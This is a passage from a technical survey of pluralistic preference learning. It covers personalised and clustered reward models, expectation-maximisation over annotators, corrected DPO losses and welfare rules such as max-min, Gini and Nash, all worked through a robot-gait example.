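VPL did as well as PReF with five answers but stopped improving after ten. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to perform equally well.

Choosing questions carefully also reduces how many each user must answer. PReF selects the pair of responses for which the user's preference is most uncertain given their earlier answers. With 15 questions chosen this way, it was as accurate as with more than 40 random ones. More features allow a finer description of each person but require more answers. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, using more than six features brought little improvement.

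Barreto and colleagues used a harder set of simulated users. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 possible users. Their low-rank model predicted about 70% of a new user's other choices after ten answers from that user. It adapted well after 30 answers, and further answers improved it only slightly.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten answers in their prompts, did no better than chance. Both models are now old, and a preference for adverbs is unusual, so the result may not hold for newer models or more natural preferences. On a separate test with users who had already supplied training data, the low-rank model and VPL scored about the same, at 61.6% and 61.5%.

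Sun and colleagues found lower accuracy in an experiment with real people. Their 42 participants chose between pairs of gambles, each of which gave one of two foods at random. The researchers trained GPT-2 on the choices of most participants and tested it on the choices of the rest.

| Answers in the prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Choices and response times | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

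The model also had each participant's own ratings of the foods, so it began with more personal information than the number of answers suggests.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers and a chatbot. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, from which PReF estimated their weights on features it had learned from simulated users. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The trial didn't include answers optimised for the average user, so some of the gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone would have liked.

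## Finding groups when the data do not say who answered

Training a separate reward model for each teacher can take hundreds or thousands of answers from each one. If teachers fall into a few groups with shared goals, training one reward model per group takes far fewer answers from each teacher, because the group's answers are pooled. But most datasets don't record which group a teacher belongs to. How much a developer can learn about the groups depends on whether each teacher's answers are linked by an ID code and whether several teachers judged the same pair.

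### Linked answers and expectation-maximisation

If each teacher's answers share a code, the usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure from 1977 for fitting models with hidden variables. Chakraborty and colleagues use it to learn the group rewards for their max-min policy. The hidden variable here is each teacher's group. If we knew the groups, we could fit their reward models in the ordinary way, and if we knew the reward models, we could sort the teachers. EM starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

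1. Choose a number of groups, K. Give each group k a different starting reward model rₖ and a share of the population ρₖ.
2. Calculate how likely teacher i's answers are under each reward model, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers.
3. Combine these likelihoods with the shares to get the probability that teacher i belongs to each group.
4. Refit each reward model to everyone's comparisons, weighting each teacher by the probability of belonging to that group. Set each group's share to the average of those probabilities.
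5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the results stop changing.

Steps 2 and 3 are the "expectation" part:

$$L_{ik} = \prod_{(x,y)\in D_i} \sigma\big(r_k(x)-r_k(y)\big), \qquad \gamma_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho_j L_{ij}}$$

Dᵢ contains teacher i's comparisons, each with the preferred response first, and γᵢₖ is the probability that teacher i belongs to group k. Step 4 is the "maximisation" part.

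Suppose robot teachers fall into two equally common groups, A and B. The current reward models predict that members of group A pick the faster gait 80% of the time and members of group B pick the slower one 80% of the time. A teacher picks the faster gait in four of five comparisons. The likelihood of these answers is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819 under A's model and 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0013 under B's, so this teacher belongs to group A with probability 0.985. After a single answer for the faster gait, the probability would be only 0.8.

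Two more teachers pick the faster gait three times and once.

| Faster gait chosen | Probability of group A | Probability of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.015 | 0.985 |

The teachers' average probability of belonging to group A is 0.6, so the group's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If all the pairs have the same reward gap, the refitted models predict that group A picks the faster gait 71% of the time and group B picks the slower one 73% of the time. The next round sorts the teachers again using these figures.

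If the 80% predictions are right, five answers per teacher put 94% of teachers in the correct group, compared with 80% for one answer.

A full round of EM never makes the data less likely under the model, but EM can settle on a poor solution. If all the reward models start identical, they stay identical, because every teacher fits each of them equally well. A developer should therefore run EM from several starting points. The groups may come out in a different order each time, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* calls label switching. When the probabilities in step 3 have no simple formula, *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests approximating them by random sampling.

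### What unlinked answers leave out

EM also runs on unlinked answers if we treat each answer as coming from a different teacher, but the groups it finds may depend entirely on the starting guess. Suppose half the teachers always want the fast gait and half always want the slow one. Each gait wins 50% of the comparisons, as it would if nobody cared how the robot walked. More answers don't help distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one, because both produce the same data.

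With three or more options, the pattern of win rates across pairs carries some information about the groups. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies when the scores of two Bradley–Terry groups can be worked out from these win rates. Five options give ten win rates, while the two groups' scores and relative size are only nine unknowns, so a solution is at least plausible. The standard used is *generic identifiability*, which allows exceptions as long as they take up zero volume in the space of possible scores.

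Two equally large groups with exactly opposite scores are one of these exceptions, since every win rate is then 50%. Populations close to the exception are hard to tell apart in practice. If 51% of teachers firmly want the opposite of what the other 49% want, every win rate is 51% or 49%. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with any confidence takes about 10,000 comparisons of one pair. The calculation also assumes exactly two groups.

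Changing the question can help more than collecting more answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from answers that a forced choice hides, such as "no preference". If teachers can declare a tie, the indifferent population will do so and the divided one won't. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that two-way labels may not be enough to separate subpopulations, and that developers need three-way or otherwise richer feedback. For instance, asking each teacher to rank three gaits links three comparisons by the same person. Two firmly opposed groups then produce only two of the six possible rankings, while indifferent teachers produce all six.

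### Linking just two answers

Shirali and colleagues ask how little annotator information would improve direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their earlier result shows that no method is guaranteed to learn the mean-utility ranking from anonymous comparisons. Nearly all reward learning minimises a sum of losses over such comparisons, and they also prove that no method of this kind can reliably estimate the variance across people in the utility gap between two responses, even with unlimited data.

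Linking each answer to one other answer from the same person is enough to get around this. They train a model to predict how likely one person is to give both answers. Let J₁ be the predicted chance that a person asked twice about x and y picks x both times, and J₂ the chance of picking x and then y. The variance in people's choice probabilities is

$$J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2$$

In the firmly divided population, J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0, so the variance is 0.25. In the indifferent population, J₁ and J₂ are both 0.25, so the variance is zero. The linked answers can be about different prompts, but then the model has to generalise to two answers about the same pair.

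Their corrected DPO uses this variance to adjust the predicted win rate:

$$P(x \succ y) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V, \qquad V = \frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

Here Δ̄ is the mean utility gap that the policy implies, and α sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has α = 0, and the theory suggests α = 1.

In the earlier two-option example, the mean gap is −1.2, but x wins 53% of comparisons. Ordinary DPO predicts a win rate of 23% at the correct gap, so fitting the data raises the estimated gap to 0.12. The corrected formula predicts 51% at the correct gap, much closer to the observed 53%. But it predicts 53% at a gap of 0.66, so training could still end up favouring x.

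Shirali and colleagues tested the correction on a toy problem with three types of user and 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. Ordinary DPO favoured the responses the middle type liked best, although mean utility was highest near the favourites of the other two types. With α = 1, the corrected policy favoured the responses with the highest mean utility, and stronger corrections increased this preference. They did not include this method in their language-model experiments.

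### Several teachers on the same pair

Several labels on one pair show how often teachers disagree about it, but not why. If three random teachers judge each pair and nothing links their answers to those they gave on other pairs, the extra labels only improve the estimate of the win rate. For example, three teachers drawn from a population split evenly between two firm preferences will all agree a quarter of the time, and so will three indifferent teachers who choose at random.

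A panel with one member of every type provides more information. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for Bradley–Terry teachers, the pairs on which such a panel is unanimous reveal the mean utility gap:

$$P(\text{all pick } x \mid \text{all agree}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u} \Delta_u\Big)$$

where Δᵤ is type u's utility gap between x and y. Suppose there are two types, with gaps of 2 and −6. Both pick x 0.2% of the time and both pick y 11.9% of the time. When they agree, they therefore pick y about 98% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of −4. Dividing by two gives −2, the correct mean. Their loss applies this correction to DPO and ignores every comparison on which the panel disagrees, which is 88% of them in this example.

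Keeping comparisons with split votes would bias the result. A direct loss depends only on the mean gap that the policy implies, but two populations with the same mean gap can produce split votes at very different rates. To avoid bias, any effects of split votes on the policy would have to cancel out in every such population. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this is possible only if split votes have no effect. Unanimous votes avoid the problem because the ratio of "all x" to "all y" depends only on the sum of the gaps.

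In their test with three simulated types, this loss raised a DPO policy's agreement with mean utility from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they resampled the simulated users' answers to each pair until all three agreed, so they never discarded a pair. A developer with real teachers would lose most of the contested pairs. Shirali and colleagues suggest instead learning a reward for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabeling the data with the average. This uses all the comparisons but requires knowing the types and training more models.

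An older use of EM, as in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016), treats the correct answer to each pair as the hidden variable. This method suits teachers who share a goal, but when their goals conflict, it counts the minority's votes as errors, as reliability estimates do.

### Clustering robot users

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies EM to linked answers from users of simulated robots. The motivation is that the maker of a medical exoskeleton must validate its software, and validating three policies is much easier than validating one per patient.

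In PREC, users label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing two. PREC first trains a network on everyone's clips without the labels, so mistakes in the labels can't affect how the network represents movement. It then uses EM to learn a small reward model for each group on top of that network. Each user is assigned to the most likely group, but also gets a weight of 0.05 in every other group's fit. This "leak" is meant to stop the reward model of a group with few members from overfitting.

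The researchers tested it on four simulated robots with 30 scripted users, who each labeled 50 clips. Each user put different weights on three qualities, including stable posture and low energy use. The table shows the average silhouette score, which measures how much closer users' true weights are to their own group's than to the nearest other group's. The maximum is 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

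| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Fit a network to each user, then cluster | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Fit each user's weights on the true qualities, then cluster | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC's advantage is largest with five groups. The methods that fit each user first have only 50 labels to work with, and errors in those fits carry over into the clusters. PREC also did better than the method that knew the true qualities.

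Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user on the one-legged hopper. They report that with 10 to 50 labels, PREC's policies served users substantially better than either one pooled policy or a separate policy for each user. With 500, separate policies gave the highest mean utility. The pooled policy was best or nearly best for the worst-off 30% of users when labels were scarce, but its results for them fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels. So grouping seems most useful when each person gives too few labels for a separate model, though the researchers have not yet tried it with real people.

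### Mixtures of experts

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, use real labels from up to 100 crowdworkers but don't try to identify groups of people. Their reward model contains four smaller models, called experts, and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets:

$$r(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(x)\, r_k(x)$$

The weights gₖ(x) add up to 1 and depend on the clip x but not on the annotator, so each clip still gets one score. The model can score different kinds of clip by different criteria, but if two annotators disagree about the same two clips, its scores have to be a compromise between them, as in an ordinary pooled model.

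The researchers trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. The single-expert model has the same design as PrefMoE but only one expert. The first two rows give scores scaled so that 100 is expert level, and the last row gives success rates.

| Tasks | Simple reward model | Model that filters suspect labels | Single expert | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
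| Mazes | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm | 62.7% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 on the walking and running tasks, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With 10 annotators, the four-expert model did about as well as the single-expert model. As the number of annotators grew, the single-expert model got worse and the four-expert model barely changed. They conclude that the experts capture different people's criteria.

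Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a larger pool of annotators may just be noisier. When they flipped an extra 30% of the labels at random, the four-expert model kept 88% of its original score and the single-expert model kept 74%. Random flips don't reflect anyone's goals, so the extra experts evidently help with noise too. The explanations for individual tasks also need care. On the medium maze, their table shows four experts scoring 65.1 and the single expert 60.4, yet Yuan and colleagues say the single expert did better there because annotators had little to disagree about.

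### Searching for Pareto-optimal rewards

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to find each group's reward function without knowing which answers came from the same person or fixing the number of groups in advance. A reward function is *Pareto-optimal* if no other reward function agrees with all the same comparisons and at least one more. If nobody makes mistakes, the reward function that matches a group's preferences is Pareto-optimal, so the researchers search for a varied set of Pareto-optimal functions.

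The POPL method begins with a pool of random reward functions and shuffles the comparisons. It removes every function that ranks the two responses in the first comparison the wrong way round. It then does the same with each following comparison, skipping any that would remove all the remaining functions, until one function is left or the comparisons run out. Repeating this with new shuffles fills a new pool. POPL then makes small random changes to the functions in the new pool and starts again. A shuffle that begins with several of group B's comparisons tends to select a function that suits group B.

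But a Pareto-optimal reward may not match any group's preferences. In the gait example, the two groups' rankings are exact opposites. All six possible rankings are Pareto-optimal, because each agrees with three of the six distinct comparisons and no two agree with the same three. If the groups supply equally many comparisons, the selection step is equally likely to return any of the six rankings, so two thirds of its choices match neither group. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore need some answers from a known group to choose that group's reward from the pool. In a simple test with numbers as options, they used a set of these answers 2% as large as the training data.

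POPL found a separate reward for each of the two groups in that test. In a small grid world where some annotators preferred the top door and others the bottom one, it learned a policy for each door, while a version of an ordinary method run many times learned only one policy.

They also tested POPL on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, using the same jailbreak test as for distributional preference learning. POPL preferred the harmful answer 17.6% of the time when it averaged the rewards in the pool, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary pooled model, but was about two points less accurate on helpfulness. Ranking responses by the tenth percentile of their rewards reduced the rate of harmful preferences to 15.0%, slightly above the rate for the best cautious model in the earlier test.

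Mistakes are a bigger problem for POPL than for EM, because a single comparison can eliminate a candidate that agrees with all the other comparisons. The theorem assumes there are no mistakes, but if 10% of comparisons are mistaken, about one selection in ten starts with a mistaken one.

### Choosing the number of groups

A developer can't use the training loss to determine how many groups there are, because adding a group nearly always lowers it. It is better to assign each teacher to a group using some of their answers, then test how well that group's reward model predicts their other answers.

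If there are too few groups, people with conflicting goals share a reward model, which causes the same problems within the group as pooling everyone. Members will then agree with their own repeated answers much more often than with each other's. If there are too many, the extra groups tend to change when the developer fits them again from a new starting point or on a different half of the data. Two of the reward models may also rank almost all responses the same way.

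Sometimes no number of groups, K, is correct. In some of Kim and colleagues' tests, users' preferences were scattered without clear clusters, so any boundary between groups was partly arbitrary. Kim and colleagues let whoever deploys the robots choose K by deciding how many policies to maintain.

### How small groups disappear

EM starts by assuming that a teacher probably belongs to a large group. Suppose group B makes up only 5% of teachers, and the reward models make the same 80% predictions as before. A teacher who gives one answer typical of group B has a 17% chance of belonging to it. With four typical answers out of five, the chance is 77%. So if teachers give few answers, EM assigns most of the minority's data to the majority's reward model, and the minority's model may never become distinct.

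Measures that stop small groups from disappearing can also change what the model learns for those groups. With PREC's leak of 0.05, a group with one member among 30 users gets 59% of its training weight from the other 29. PrefMoE penalises its router for using some experts more than others, and without this penalty one expert took over within 1,000 rounds of training. But the penalty pushes the router towards using the experts equally, and real groups are rarely the same size.

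A developer can spot a vanishing group by watching its estimated share fall towards zero over successive rounds. A group that never formed is harder to notice. The best sign is a set of teachers who reliably give the same answers when asked the same questions again, but whose answers every reward model predicts badly.

### Groups that don't reflect goals

EM finds whatever split best explains the answers, and that split may separate careful teachers from less careful ones. Suppose everyone prefers the same responses, but half the teachers pick the better one 95% of the time and the other half 65%. EM with two groups can fit these answers with a reward gap between the better and worse response of 2.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. The two reward models rank responses the same way but on different scales, and teachers in the second group are less likely to repeat their own answers if asked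 again. One reward model with a separate reliability for each teacher would suit these data better.

Groups can also form around preferences about writing style. Some teachers might tend to choose longer answers or ones with bullet points, even when they agree with everyone else about the content. Groups can also reflect the kind of text judged. If one batch of teachers judged mostly coding answers and another mostly poems, each group's reward model can end up specialising in one of them. Comparing the groups with batch records, and each group's scores with response length, can reveal these patterns.

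A more direct test is to have members of every group judge the same new pairs of responses, matched for length and format. If the groups still disagree about the content, and disagree again when asked later, the split probably reflects different goals. If the disagreement disappears, the original split came from different tastes in presentation or from the groups happening to judge different pairs.

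## Choosing behaviour when the separate rewards conflict

Separate reward models show a developer what each group wants, but somebody still has to decide what the system does. Pooling settles this during fitting, usually without anyone noticing, whereas keeping teachers separate postpones the decision and makes it explicit. Adikari and colleagues designed LEMUR to find the possible trade-offs between teachers, but they leave it to other work to determine which trade-off is fair.

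The choice in the original gait example was easy because the medium gait was worth 0.8 to everyone. Suppose instead that the medium gait is clumsy and worth only 0.3.

| | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to group A (60%) | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Utility to group B (40%) | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Mean utility | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

### Adding up utilities

The simplest rule is to weight each group by its share of the population and choose the gait with the highest mean utility, which is the fast gait at 0.6. A weighted mean never picks an option if another is better for everyone, and it lets a small group with a lot at stake outweigh a large group with little at stake, as the poorer students would in the college-aid example. But here it leaves group B with nothing. A sum treats utilities of 1 and 0 as no worse than two utilities of 0.5, so *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement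 Learning* (2026) describes sums as efficient and impartial but generally not equitable.

The answer also depends on the units of utility. If we double group B's utilities, the fast gait stays at 0.6 and the slow gait rises to 0.8, so the weighted mean picks slow. Yet group B would still make the same choice between any two gaits or mixtures of gaits. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) explains that multiplying someone's rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best for that person. We therefore can't learn the scale of people's rewards by watching what they do, although the scale can change which policy maximises the sum.

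Comparisons don't determine the scale either, because a separate reward model learns a teacher's utility multiplied by β. Suppose β is 5 in group A and 10 in group B. The learned rewards then run from 0 to 5 for A and 0 to 10 for B, and their weighted mean is highest for the slow gait. Group B's influence doubles just because its members answered more carefully. Showing people the same pairs again doesn't solve this, since how often they repeat their answers also depends on the utility gap multiplied by β.

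The same ambiguity in scale does no harm when teachers share a goal. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares methods that give each annotator a separate reliability. These methods' scores also have an arbitrary scale, but all the annotators share one set of scores, so changing its scale can't favour anyone.

When people's goals conflict, a developer has to put everyone's rewards on a common scale, and every way of doing so requires an assumption that the developer can't confirm from the preference comparisons.

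| Normalisation | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Use the learned rewards as they are | Everyone is equally careful, so larger gaps mean stronger preferences |
| Stretch each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1 | The gap between the best and worst options matters equally to everyone |
| Give everyone's rewards the same variance | Everyone cares equally, on average, about the responses in the dataset |
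| Match everyone's rewards on one reference pair | That pair matters equally to everyone |
| Replace rewards with ranks | Every step in every person's ranking matters equally |

Scaling each group's utilities from 0 to 1 makes the result depend on which options exist. Suppose the robot can also hop. Group A hates hopping and values it at −1, while group B values it at 0. Rescaling group A's utilities to run from 0 to 1 now gives the slow gait 0.5 instead of 0. This raises the slow gait's mean to 0.7, above the fast gait's 0.6, although nobody wants the robot to hop. The scaling also gives a person who barely cares how the robot walks as much influence as someone the robot might knock over.

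### Protecting the worst-off

The max-min rule, which Chakraborty and colleagues use to train language models, chooses the policy under which the worst-served group does best:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\; F_g(\pi)$$

where F_g is the training objective with group g's reward. If the robot has to use one gait all the time, the rule picks medium, because fast and slow each leave one group with nothing. That protects minorities however small they are, which is also the main objection to it. If group A made up 99% of the population, max-min would still pick medium and cost each of its members 0.7 to give everyone else 0.3.

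Max-min depends on a common scale even more than the weighted mean does, because it compares people's levels of utility as well as their gains. If we add 1 to all of group B's utilities, group B never looks worse off than group A, and the rule picks fast. Adding that constant would not change the choice under the weighted mean. Small groups also tend to supply the least data, so the least accurate reward model may decide the outcome.

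*MPO* (2025) argues that max-min training and training on a weighted sum of rewards are both unstable, because the objectives compete, and compute-intensive, because they need several reward models and further reinforcement learning. It proposes combining preferences in a post-processing step instead.

Generalised Gini welfare is a compromise between the mean and max-min. It sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the most weight:

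$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k\, u_{(k)}, \qquad u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}, \qquad a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_n$$

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility anyone gets, and the weights aₖ add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary mean. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives max-min, which *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a special case. Economists devised the formula to measure income inequality. According to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), positive, decreasing weights make it equitable, and sorting the utilities makes it impartial, because the result doesn't depend on who gets which utility.

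Suppose there are five teachers, three from group A and two from group B. With weights in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1, fast scores 0.4, medium 0.3 and slow 0.2, so fast still wins. With weights in the ratio 16:8:4:2:1, fast drops to 0.23 and medium wins. The developer can therefore set the weights according to how much inequality to accept, but has to justify them, and the rule still needs the rewards to be on a common scale.

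Another compromise is Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. Doubling group B's utilities multiplies every product by the same factor, so it can't change the winner, but adding a constant to them can. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a family of rules with one parameter, γ, for aversion to inequality. Setting γ = 0 gives the mean, γ = 1 gives Nash welfare, and the limit as γ grows is max-min.

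Rules that consider how utility is distributed among people also require more data from each person. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which of two responses is better under an egalitarian rule. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under mild conditions on the structure of preferences.

### Lotteries over policies

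If the robot walks fast on half its trips and slowly on the other half, each group gets 0.5 on average, more than the 0.3 it gets from the medium gait. The table compares the rules with and without lotteries, using the five teachers for Gini welfare and each group's share for Nash welfare.

| Rule | Best fixed gait | Best lottery | Average utility to A | Average utility to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
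| Weighted mean | Fast | Always fast | 1 | 0 |
| Gini, 5:4:3:2:1 | Fast | Half fast, half slow | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gini, 16:8:4:2:1 | Medium | Half fast, half slow | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nash welfare | Medium | 60% fast, 40% slow | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Max-min | Medium | Half fast, half slow | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Max-min training finds such a lottery by itself, because a policy already assigns probabilities to behaviours. With an even starting policy and λ = 0.1, the best policy under Chakraborty and colleagues' objective walks fast 47% of the time, slowly 47% of the time and at a medium pace 6% of the time. Nash learning from human feedback, despite its name, doesn't maximise Nash welfare.

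Max-min responds to a change of scale in the opposite way from the weighted mean. If we double group B's utilities, group B looks better off, and the best lottery selects walking fast two thirds of the time. Someone who wants more influence therefore has an incentive to exaggerate their preferences under the weighted mean and to understate them under max-min.

Whether a lottery is fair depends on whether we apply the welfare formula before or after averaging over outcomes. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* applies it to each party's expected return, which gives the even lottery a max-min score of 0.5. *When to Ask a Question* calculates the welfare of each outcome and then averages. The even lottery then scores 0, because each trip leaves one group with nothing, and the medium gait is better. The first paper argues that only its method properly guarantees fairness.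 I think that is right when outcomes average out over time. If the robot draws again for each of a thousand trips, both groups get about half of what they want. But one group always loses if the robot draws once and keeps the result, and having had an equal chance is poor compensation.

A lottery between the behaviours that each group prefers suits decisions that recur, provided that mixing those behaviours does no damage. A chatbot can vary the style of its stories this way, but it shouldn't choose the dose of a medicine at random. How often the system draws also matters. A robot can give both groups a fair share by drawing a gait for each trip, but it may fall if it draws a new one at every step.

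Separate policies are possible when each person can get a different outcome without affecting anyone else much, as with private answers to cooking questions. People have to share one outcome when a single action affects everyone and can't be repeated or divided. For example, a forum either removes a post or leaves it up. A robot carrying passengers from both groups can't walk at two speeds at once, so the developer must still choose between fast and medium.

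### Rules that do not need a common scale

Alamdari and colleagues compare people's rankings of whole policies, including mixtures of policies, instead of their utilities. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible descriptions form a geometric shape called the *state-action occupancy polytope*. A person's rating of a policy is the share of the shape's volume occupied by policies that person likes less.

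When the only decision is which of three gaits to use, the shape is a triangle containing every possible lottery over them. Both groups prefer the even lottery to 64% of the lotteries in the triangle, and the medium gait to 30% of them. Doubling group B's utilities doesn't change these percentages. *Quantile fairness* sets a minimum percentage that a policy must reach for everyone. The highest minimum that any policy can meet here is 64%, which the even lottery achieves.

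Another rule, the *proportional veto core*, lets 40% of the people veto 40% of the policies. They can block a policy if more than 60% of all policies would be better for every one of them. In the gait example, Group B can therefore block the policy of always walking fast. The policies that remain mix fast and slow walking, with the robot walking fast between about 47% and 65% of the time.

Alamdari and colleagues found quantile fairness especially appealing in their experiments. Voting rules such as Borda count are harder to compute in this setting, though the researchers found practical solutions with mixed-integer programming. One weakness of volume is that it depends on how the developer lists the options. Adding copies of the slow gait creates more policies that group B likes. Group B then rates the even lottery lower and group A rates it higher, so quantile fairness shifts towards the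 slow gait. Near-duplicates distort Borda count in a similar way.

### Several policies instead of one

If each user can have a separate robot, the simplest solution is to offer a fast one and a slow one and let people choose. Both groups then get a utility of 1, and the developer doesn't need a common scale or a record of who is in which group. LEMUR ends with a similar choice among six policies.

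Someone still has to decide which policies to offer, and has to test each one. Users may also choose badly, particularly when they can't see the consequences. A patient, for example, may not notice that one medical chatbot is less careful than another. A menu also doesn't help when users must share one outcome. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) studies small portfolios of policies for a decision-maker who hasn't settled on a welfare rule. The aim is to include, for each rule in a range, at least one policy that does nearly as well as possible under that rule.

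Giving each user their own policy fits people's preferences more closely than offering a short menu of policies, and people don't have to know in advance what they want. But the system has to estimate each person's reward, often from few answers, and any error affects that person directly.

### Pairwise calibration

A small set of reward functions might represent a population without any record of who gave each answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), propose that the set should reproduce how people split on each pair. If 60% of annotators prefer fast to slow, reward functions with 60% of the total weight should also score fast higher. For k reward functions with weights αⱼ, the predicted share is

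$$\hat p(x \succ y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x) > r_j(y)\big]$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The set is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if the average squared difference between the predicted and true shares is at most ε.

The set can be small. If we picked k annotators at random and weighted their true reward functions equally, the expected squared error on a pair would be at most 1/(4k), as in an opinion poll. So 25 reward functions would be enough for an ε of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. This proves that a good set exists but doesn't give us a way to find one, because nobody observes the annotators' true rewards. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for one prompt with all the true shares known, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

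Halpern and colleagues train the reward functions one at a time. They fit the first to the observed vote shares, and each later one to the difference between those shares and the current set's predictions. After each addition, they readjust all the weights. The data must include several annotators per pair, but need not include codes linking each person's answers.

Eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B were trained on each of four datasets. Each set's error was compared with the lowest error any single reward function could achieve if it counted as a 100% vote for whichever response it scored higher. Sets of two to four models already had lower error than this limit on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

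That limit is a weak baseline for contested data. Two exactly opposite reward functions with equal weights predict a 50–50 split on every pair, so they contain no information about anyone's preferences. Yet their squared error is lower than the limit by 0.75 − s, where s is the average share of annotators who side with the majority.

| Dataset | Average majority share | Error of two opposite rewards, compared with the limit |
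|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM (labels from models) | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit summaries | 84% | 0.09 higher |

Beating the limit on the Reddit summaries is therefore better evidence of learning than beating it on MultiPref. An ordinary pooled model that predicts probabilities would have been a harder baseline for all four. The reward models ranked answers differently from one another, but models that were just noisy would too.

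A perfectly calibrated set may also misrepresent people's actual preferences. In the gait example, weighting group A's ranking at 60% and group B's at 40% reproduces every win rate, but so does weighting every possible ranking except group B's at 20% each. If the robot picked a ranking at random from the second set and used its top gait, it would use the medium gait 40% of the time, though that gait is nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't identify the true mixture or the share of people who like each option best.

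They suggest three ways to use the set once a policy has been trained on each reward. The system can show answers from all the policies or condense them into one statement, choose the policy that best matches a user's declared preference, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish the corresponding aims of covering the range of views, following a stated perspective and matching the population's shares. Success at one doesn't imply success at another. In their example, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of the same size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that gives each group the other's rate matches the overall share of 50% but serves both groups badly.

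### Proportional sets of rewards

Calibration allows large errors on some pairs if the average error is low. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask for guarantees that hold in every case. They start with complete rankings from n people and look for k equally weighted rankings that represent them. A developer could then train one reward function for each of the k rankings. The table gives three kinds of proportionality, where t is any whole number from 1 to k.

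| Kind | If at least t × n/k people ... | ... then at least t of the k rankings must | Always possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | put an option among their top ℓ | put it among their top ℓ | Yes |
| Solid coalitions | rank the same set of options above all others | rank that set above all others | Yes |
| Pairwise | prefer x to y | put x above y | No |

With ten gait teachers and k = 5, a set with three copies of group A's ranking and two of group B's satisfies all three. With k = 2, an option or coalition needs five supporters to be guaranteed a place. Group B has only four members, so two copies of group A's ranking are enough to satisfy all three. A group whose members all have the same ranking is guaranteed a ranking of its own only if k is at least 1 divided by the group's share of the total. A 5% minority would need a set of 20, which is a strong argument against very small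 sets.

The proof for solid coalitions also gives a fast algorithm. It treats each person's ranking as a path through growing sets, such as {fast}, then {fast, medium}, then all three gaits, and sends k/n units of flow along each path. A standard result on networks then turns the fractional flow into k whole paths, with the number through each set at least its original flow, rounded down. For positional proportionality, the algorithm fills a table with the required number of copies of each option, then rearranges each row until every column is a valid ranking.

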